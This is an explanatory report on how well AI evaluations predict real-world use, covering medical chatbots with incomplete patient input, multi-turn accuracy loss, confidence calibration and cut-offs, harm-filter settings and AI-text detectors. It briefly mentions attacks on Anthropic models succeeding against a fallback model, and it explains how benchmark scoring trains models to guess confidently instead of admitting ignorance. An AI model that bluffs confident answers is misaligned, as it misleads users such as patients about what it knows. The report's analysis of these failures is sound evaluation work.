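The first two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Testing without safeguards is useful because it shows what could happen if they failed, but it can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. In the agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but the version customers use has further safeguards that may stop some of those requests.

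In the last row, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would behave much like Mythos 5 because the two are the same underlying model. That reasoning is sensible for the answers Fable 5 gives itself, but it doesn't automatically apply when Opus 4.8 answers in its place. The difference is probably small for this result, since Anthropic found a similarly low level of bad behaviour in Opus 4.8, but it can matter more elsewhere. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 did so against the fallback model, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed all of them.

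The host of an open-weight model decides whether to use any filters. If the vendor measured safety with its own filters on, an operator can infer little from the result about a copy that runs without them.

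## How do language models do on the inputs people really give?

A benchmark question normally contains everything needed to answer it in one tidy message. Real users leave out facts, mistype words and mention the important detail several messages later, so an operator can copy the vendor's configuration exactly and still get worse answers than the published score suggests. Researchers have tested these input faults separately, much as face recognition researchers test blur and head angle one at a time.

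### Patients who leave things out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly short of breath. The 1,298 participants in Britain had to work out what was wrong and choose a next step, such as treating themselves at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used search engines and other familiar sources, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*.

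When tested alone on the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* reports that these results were no better than the control group's.

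Adding a user therefore lowered accuracy by at least 60 percentage points in identifying the condition and 12 in choosing the action. The second drop is smaller partly because the models were not very good at choosing the action on their own.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Users often gave incomplete or wrong details, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information, according to Nature Asia (2026). For example, if a man writes only that his head hurts after a night out, his description fits a hangover. The model lacks the facts that would suggest bleeding around the brain unless he adds that the pain was sudden and extreme.

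Users can also fail to use a model's good advice, even when they are doctors. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did only modestly better than without it, and still scored below the best models working alone. The physicians left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. Had they included all of them, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and the model's own.

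Bean's participants described symptoms from a written scenario, and real patients might describe their own better or worse. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle vague descriptions better. But the physicians' results suggest that a better model does not close the gap by itself, because people can still overlook its advice.

### Typing errors, tone and spacing

Patients also write in different styles, which should not affect the medical advice they get. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 invented messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed each in nine ways without altering the medical facts. They gave the changed versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician,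 or get a resource such as a test.

Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they reran the original message. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the advice on whether to manage at home changed with each of six of the nine alterations than in those reruns.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
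|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic language worsened the advice most. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as swapping the patient's gender did, but did not clearly shift it towards less care.

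Gourabathina and colleagues add that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. If so, the models made fewer errors of the opposite kind, such as sending people to a doctor unnecessarily. Raising a face recognition threshold similarly produces more misses and fewer false positives. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would not notice that the models were telling more sick people to stay at home.

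After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Under most of the changes, the models also wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than men. When the researchers removed every mention of gender, similar gaps appeared between the patients the models predicted to be women and those they predicted to be men.

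A second experiment tested whether the models found the right diagnosis in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Accuracy fell by about 7 points after the changes. The average fall was 7.5 points when the model received the case as a single text and 7.6 when it had to draw the facts out over several turns, so the figures do not support the researchers' claim that conversation makes the problem worse.

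The size of these effects is uncertain. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the tone and gender changes to the messages and also classified all the models' answers to the patient messages. Its dramatic versions of the Reddit posts were about 10% longer than the originals, and some of the added words may have carried medical meaning that a doctor might reasonably respond to as well.

Two later experiments therefore compared models with clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or style of writing changed. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), clinicians' accuracy barely changed with the patient's gender and changed somewhat more with tone. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the patient needed a visit in 95.3% of baseline cases and 73.6% of cases with dramatic language. The baseline included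 cases that had no dramatic version, so this comparison overstates or understates the effect by an unknown amount. The results of MedGemma, a medical model, differed by an average of only 2.4 points when the tone changed, so an operator might avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model. GPT-4o is an old model, so its results do not show how much the best models of late 2026 react to tone.

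### A task spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models all the facts of a task, but gradually. In one example, a school mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the gradual version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the other facts one message at a time, with the melting last.

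The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A model that answers before it gets the last fact, about the melting, will give three hours and then have to change its answer.

The researchers split 600 tasks in this way, covering programming, database queries, software commands, mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries. They tested 15 models and ran each task ten times in each format, with a second language model playing the user. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the facts came gradually. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, wrote a correct database query 97.3% of the time from a complete request and 43.8% of the time from a gradual one.

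As a check, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting and rewording the tasks had done little harm. Most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages.

Laban and colleagues separate two kinds of loss, using a model's scores on repeated runs of the same task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

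unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between that score and the score on a bad run. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the good-run score fell from 83 to 71 and the bad-run score fell from 70 to 20. An operator who sees a demonstration go well therefore learns little about the answers users get on bad runs.

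Some obvious remedies did not work. The two models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as the others. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes single answers much more consistent, still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. Repeating the facts helped more, as these averages over four of the tasks show:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
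|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a final recap of everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |

An operator cannot easily use the last method, because software cannot identify a user's final message when it arrives. A user can get better results by asking the model to summarise everything said so far and pasting the summary into a new conversation.

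The simulated user was unusually helpful in that it stated its goal in the first message, never changed its mind and eventually supplied every necessary fact. The scoring was generous too, since a model got credit for its best attempt at any point in the conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore think real losses are probably larger. But few people reveal a task in such small pieces. The researchers tested this on 31 complicated tasks and found that splitting them into just two messages caused a large drop.

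Models can do worse on long inputs even without a conversation. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells software that selects short passages for models to read, so it benefits from this finding. Operators who give a model long email chains should still test it on inputs of that length.

### How far have newer models closed the gap?

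Newer models lose less accuracy when facts arrive gradually, but the loss is still large. When Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, about 30% smaller than for the much older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so an operator cannot use ordinary benchmark scores to choose a model for conversations. The researchers limited every answer to 1,000 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, and other settings might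 give different losses.

Their experiment also shows part of the cause. They replayed finished conversations but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations and made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail. Some of these results would have changed on any rerun, but performance improved strongly on software commands and got worse on programming. This suggests that a model's earlier replies mislead it on some tasks and help it on others, so an operator that deleted them all would do harm as well as good.

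*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models did worse when a request came gradually over several messages, with every method it tried for letting them look up information. Training looks more promising. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer gradual requests as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. If the method works equally well on large models, vendors could remove most of this gap.

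### What can simulated patients show?

The strongest medical results come from tests in which nobody has to describe their own symptoms. In 2025 Microsoft tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could ask questions and order tests, and it found the right diagnosis in 85.5% of cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, *AI vs doctors*, 2025).

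Carvalho and colleagues object that Microsoft restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and other help that doctors normally have. This weakens the comparison with physicians but does not affect MAI-DxO's own score.

These results are good evidence that an AI system can decide what to ask and which tests to order, skills that ordinary exam questions don't measure. They don't show what happens when a frightened patient misunderstands the question, forgets a medicine or gives up halfway. The models in Bean's study also did well until people had to supply the facts and act on the answers.

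The journal's cases have a diagnosis to find, so they resemble mated searches in face recognition. A high score on them does not show how often the system would find a disease in a worried but healthy person. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reports that the company's 2025 evaluation also measured spending on medical tests. That measure would reveal some unnecessary testing, but not a wrong diagnosis in someone with no disease.

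A *Science* study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to real conditions by including actual emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. This supports using such a model to advise hospital staff, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot for patients at home, because trained hospital staff examine patients and record what they find.

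Tidy tests can also make a model look worse than it is. One study had found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of that study and identified the forced choice between options A, B, C and D as one cause of failure. In one experiment, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 points. A second experiment, closer to the original method, did not support the conclusion that natural conversation solves the problem. An operator whose product gives free-form advice should therefore be wary of multiple-choice results, good or bad.

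### Does asking for the missing facts help?

In one respect, an incomplete message is a much less serious problem than a blurred photograph, because a language model can ask the user for a missing fact, while an officer can rarely get a better picture.

However, models often don't ask for missing information. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user would have supplied the missing fact in response to a relevant question, but the models tended to guess and offer a full solution too early. Telling them in the system prompt that the request would probably be incomplete raised performance by only about 1%.

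A language model's guess is also harder to notice than a failed face search. When a face search uses a fixed threshold, a blurred still usually produces an empty list, so the officer knows the search found nothing. A language model that lacks an important fact often gives a complete, fluent answer anyway, much as a face search without a threshold always returns somebody.

Better-designed conversations seem to help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered users of the Google Health App either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions that followed set steps to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and users felt better prepared after them. Medical safety was similarly high in all groups. The study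 did not measure whether diagnoses improved, but it suggests that an operator gains more by planning the conversation than by adding a single line to the prompt.

Longer conversations do not necessarily produce better results. The physicians in the GPT-5.4 experiment averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with the model, and those who sent more messages did not score higher. A question from the model helps only if it asks for a fact that matters, the user knows the answer, and the model uses that answer.

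### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can collect messages that people have already written instead of inventing users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Part of the fall may be because a patient's second question is harder than the first. Laban's design avoids this problem by using the same task in both formats.

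In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. But the model that marked the answers had no access to evidence from earlier in the conversation, so it may have wrongly penalised answers that relied on it.

Real conversations are also hard to obtain. Chatbot companies have huge numbers of them, but can't simply publish them because they contain people's names, illnesses and family troubles. Outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that people posted publicly or agreed to share. Someone who describes a rash to strangers on Reddit may write more fully than someone typing to a chatbot in private, and people with the most embarrassing problems may not post at all. Long conversations are scarce as well. Only 40 of the 238 conversations in *ThReadMed-QA* reached a sixth message, and those 40 patients were probably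 not typical.

The operator has an advantage here because its logs show what its users write. It could test a new model on a sample of those messages, with the users' permission and their names removed. But the logs contain little from people who gave up after one bad answer and nothing from people who never tried the product.

Recorded conversations also make it hard to test whether a model asks good questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which judges models' conduct rather than their accuracy, gives each model a real conversation up to a certain message and has it write the next reply. The user's following message stays the same whatever the model writes, so if the model asks how long a headache has lasted, the recorded patient cannot answer. Measuring whether the question would have helped requires live users, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Such trials are slow, and by the time theirs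 appeared in 2026, the vendors had replaced all three models it tested with newer ones.

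## Can operators set a sound confidence cut-off for a language model?

An operator that wants its product to decline doubtful questions, or pass them to a person, needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. It can set a sound cut-off for that estimate if it tests the cut-off on a sample of its own users' questions, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. If it picks 0.9 just because that sounds high, the product may give far more wrong answers than the operator expects.

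### Where the number comes from

One source of confidence scores is the model's token probabilities. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gives "B" a probability of 0.85, the operator can use 0.85 as the confidence. Longer answers are harder to score because the model spreads its probability over many possible wordings, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer, but each wording gets only part of that answer's total probability.

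The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the host hides the token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their token probabilities.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. This multiplies the computation needed, and it fails when a model repeats its mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the right answer is 1.

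Finally, a separate program can estimate whether the model is right. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) does this from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question, so an operator would normally need an open-weight model. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) calls such sources of confidence "fundamentally different signals". A cut-off chosen for one of them does not carry over to another.

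### A worked example of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers at each level of confidence are right about that often. Suppose an operator marks 1,000 answers from an invented model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 360 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 10 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

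0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 percentage points

This model is overconfident at every level, but a low calibration error would not be enough to make its confidence numbers useful. A model that was right 72% of the time and stated 72% for every answer would have a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence numbers would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem. The *Brier score* partly corrects for it. The score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.181, which is better than the 0.202 scored by the model that always states 72%.

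### Coverage and error

With a cut-off, the operator gives up some answers to avoid some errors. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the product still answers. For the model in the table:

| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 280 | 28% |
| 70% | 70% | 130 | 19% |
| 90% | 40% | 40 | 10% |

An operator that took the 95% literally would expect 20 wrong answers at the highest cut-off but get 40. That cut-off also sends staff 600 questions, 360 of which the model had answered correctly.

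*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that calibration is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for setting a cut-off. A sound cut-off depends on right answers getting higher confidence than wrong ones. If the model in the table halved all its confidence figures, it would be badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 45% would select the same answers as 90% did before. The argument holds for an operator that has marked answers and can look up the error rate at each cut-off. An operator without marked answers has to treat the stated confidence as the probability that an answer is right, so calibration matters a great deal.

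### How well calibrated are current models?

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 private questions and had them state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. Two models did better than the human tester. Larger models and higher reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones, so an operator has to check calibration again when it upgrades. The test is small, and an operator whose users ask open questions should not rely on results from multiple-choice tasks.

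*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used much harder questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and it assigned a probability to each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. When a problem it settled was paired at random with one it did not, the settled problem had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking this good would help someone decide which problems to try first, but no cut-off could cleanly separate successes from failures, because many failures would still score above many successes.

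Training affects these results. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training a model to reason with rewards only for right answers often worsens its calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. Adding a Brier score to the reward improved both accuracy and calibration. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* rewarded the ranking of answers instead. In a simulated medical task, its method was the only one tested that reached the target accuracy while answering a reasonable share of questions, although its calibration error was higher than the Brier method's.

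### When the questions get harder

Statisticians have methods for choosing a cut-off that keeps errors below a set limit. This guarantee assumes that future questions are like the ones used to choose the cut-off. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites findings that the guarantee fails when the data shift, unless somebody verifies it again.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several of these methods on questions that did not arrive in random order, for example with the easy ones first. On medical exam questions with a limit of 20% errors, two methods exceeded the limit in all ten runs. On school mathematics with a limit of 5% errors, another method allowed 14.6%. The paper's own method stayed within the limit every time.

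A cut-off can also fail by being too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) allowed up to 10% errors and set a cut-off using hard questions. When the researchers applied that cut-off to easy questions, the system answered almost none of them. A cut-off set using easy questions let it answer all of them, with 0.8% errors. No cut-off could meet the limit on the hard questions, so the system was right not to answer them.

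Passing doubtful cases to a second, more expensive model may help less than an operator hopes. *SHIFT-JEV* cites evidence that cheap decision models and the language models that check them make mistakes on the same items, much as face recognition software and human reviewers can both mistake the same look-alike for the right person.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer an explanation for language models' confident errors. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

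Part of the explanation concerns a model's first stage of training, on a huge collection of text. A model cannot work out a birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but guessing scores better on most tests. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers simply as right or wrong, and only the tenth, WildBench, could give any credit for "I don't know". A developer that trains its models to do well on such tests therefore trains them to guess when they don't know the answer.

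They propose to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. A tester can then check whether the model answers fewer questions, and gets more of them right, as the target rises.

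The scoring argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score on these tests. It does not show how much of the problem in today's models comes from the tests, though the training experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* support the idea. Kalai and colleagues also accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in a particular use, which a general benchmark cannot take into account. An operator knows its use and could put a confidence target in its system prompt, but it can find out whether the model follows that target only by counting errors at several targets.

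### Harm filters

Many operators already use cut-offs that they may never have chosen. Companies that host models offer filters that score prompts and answers for harmful content, such as hate speech or violence, and operators can usually change the level at which a filter acts.

| Service | What the level measures | Default | Can the operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Gemini | Probability and severity of harm, or probability alone | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models | Yes, apart from built-in protections |
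| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (2024 documentation) | Severity | Blocks medium and high | Only with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft, Windows AI | Severity | Medium | No, only make it stricter |
| OpenAI, moderation service | A score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories | Flags content but does not block it | The operator decides whether to use it |

The Google row comes from Google's *Safety and content filters*, and the Azure row comes from Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Google's built-in protections cover severe harms such as child exploitation and are always active, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*. "Medium" on a scale of severity and "medium" on a scale of probability are different cut-offs, so an operator that changes host cannot simply copy its setting.

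Defaults also change. In an older copy of Google's documentation for its Gemini developer service, the default in every category was "Block some", which stops content with a medium or high probability of harm. In a later copy, the default is "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for most others. An operator that had never set a level could therefore lose these filters by moving to a newer model. Google's *Safety settings* advises developers to work out during prototyping whether they need a stricter or looser level.

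OpenAI leaves more to the operator. OpenAI's *Moderation* tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Its example is a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A film archive would probably publish the frame even though a children's app would not. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks how to choose a threshold, and someone replies by asking OpenAI to publish the score at which it flags content.

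Developers also get conflicting advice on what the scores mean. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* quotes earlier guidance that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", while *OpenAI Moderation*, a guide to a software library from mozilla.ai, calls them calibrated. OpenAI's current guide describes them as the model's confidence and warns that cut-offs may need recalibration because the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

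One cut-off for every category would be a poor choice. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates how well the moderation model's scores identify harmful text across all possible cut-offs, where 1 is perfect. The rating is 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. These tests date from September 2024.

### Detectors of AI-written text

A school that checks essays with an AI-text detector also relies on a cut-off, and a false positive can mean a disciplinary case against an honest student. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of more than six million texts and tested 12 detectors on it. The detectors could reach the high accuracy quoted for them only by wrongly flagging a lot of human writing as AI-generated. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts,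 though they could not get ZeroGPT's rate below 16.9%.

*Who Writes What* (2025) reprints the share of human texts in RAID that several free detectors flagged when the threshold was simply a round number:

| Detector | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | 6.14% | 2.91% | 1.46% | 0.25% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% |
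| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |

At 0.50, one detector flagged no human texts and another flagged nearly all of them.

The leading commercial detectors now do far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human texts from before 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero flagged 0.7%, Originality.ai 0.1% and Pangram none. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions at their default settings on 495 passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts.

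A detector with a low false positive rate may still miss many AI-generated texts. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts that Jabarian and Imas generated with Claude Opus 4. When they chose the best threshold for each type of text, it missed at most 4.4% of that model's texts and falsely flagged at most 2.2% of human-written texts in any type. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. These lower error rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it can accept, then find the threshold that meets it on relevant texts. NIST sets thresholds for face recognition in the same way.

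Schools can undo a detector's low error rate through their own rules. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the essays of real applicants to an American master's programme through two detectors. Applicants before 2023 had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, so nearly every flag in those years was false. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

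| What counts as AI use | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Each applicant sent about five essays, so the detector had about five chances to make a mistake. For single essays, the loosest GPTZero rule had a false positive rate of only 1.0% to 1.6%.

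Light AI editing also makes it difficult to set a sound cut-off. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts to which one language model had made extremely minor changes, and GPTZero flagged 65%. These flags are correct if a school bans all AI, but most are false accusations if it allows students to correct their grammar with AI.

Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, limits what a school can do with low scores. The score is the percentage of a document that Turnitin marks as AI-written, so 30% does not mean a 30% chance of cheating. Turnitin shows an asterisk in place of scores from 1% to 19% because false positives are more common in that range. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide dates this change to July 2024. According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin puts the false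 positive rate for whole documents below 1% for scores of 20% or more, and checked this figure on 800,000 pieces of writing from before GPT. At that rate, a university that gets 100,000 entirely human essays a year could still have up to 1,000 falsely flagged.

### How far the likeness to face recognition goes

Harm filters and text detectors closely resemble face recognition. Their scores are not reliable probabilities, each product has its own scale, and an update can make an old threshold wrong. What a flag means also depends on the base rate, even if the detector's accuracy stays the same. In 2022, virtually all of the applicants whom GPTZero flagged at its strictest setting were innocent. In 2025, it flagged 56.1% of applicants at that setting. If it still wrongly flagged 1.4% of innocent applicants, at most about one flagged applicant in 40 was innocent.

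Unlike a face recognition system, a text detector also has to look for something that keeps changing. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed depended strongly on which version of a language model rewrote them. A school's miss rate can therefore rise when a vendor releases a new language model, even if the school and its detector stay the same.

A confidence cut-off for a language model gives less protection against poor inputs than a match threshold does in face recognition. A blurred face usually scores too low to pass a fixed threshold, but a language model that lacks an important fact may still be highly confident. However, a stated confidence is at least meant to be a probability, and an operator can often find out whether an answer was right. The operator could have experts mark 500 answers that passed the cut-off. If 15 were wrong, the true error rate on such questions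 would probably be below 5%. The operator should also mark some answers that the cut-off blocked, to see how many of them were correct.

A school can rarely find out who wrote an essay, much as a police officer can rarely find out who is in a still from a shop camera. But the school may have essays on file from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Running the detector on those would show how often each cut-off wrongly flags work by that school's students, but not how many AI-written essays it misses.

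## How can an evaluation state the conditions under which it holds?

A school that runs a detector on its own old essays learns how a cut-off works on its students' writing. But most operators start from somebody else's test and have to work out whether it applies to them. A test report can make that easier by describing which inputs and settings the test covered, how the errors changed across them, and which conditions the tester has no results for.

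### What carmakers state

Makers of automated cars call such a description an *operational design domain*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system should work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the car could drive itself at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. When those conditions ended, the system alerted the driver to take over, and it braked the car to a stop if the driver did not respond.

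Limits like these help only if the system can detect when it has reached them. A car can measure its speed, and software can measure the blur in a photograph, but software can't easily tell when a patient has failed to mention that a headache came on suddenly. A stated domain is also only a design claim, and the maker still has to show by testing that the car drives safely within it.

### Error rates for each kind of input

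The National Physical Laboratory's report on Cognitec's algorithm gives error rates at five thresholds, but only for sharp photographs, so a police force with blurred stills can't tell how much worse its own results would be.

A fuller report would give the error rates at each of several levels of image quality. Adding thresholds takes almost no extra work, because each search produces a score that the tester can compare with any threshold afterwards. Adding quality levels takes more work because it requires more photographs, and five levels each of blur, head angle and lighting combine to make 125 kinds of image. A tester can keep the number manageable by grouping images by their source, such as doorbell cameras, or by an overall quality score.

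An operator could then apply the results to its own mix of images. In the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.495, 99.8% of mated searches with good photographs returned someone, compared with 33.0% of those with faces of 18 × 18 pixels. If one in ten of a force's mated searches used faces that small and the rest used good photographs, about 93% of all its mated searches would return someone. If half used faces that small, about 66% would.

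### Refusing poor inputs

A vendor can also have the system refuse inputs below a minimum quality. Google did this with a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months the system refused 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many nurses had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and they thought a person could have read some of the ones the system refused. Patients whose photographs were refused could also have to travel to a specialist at another hospital.

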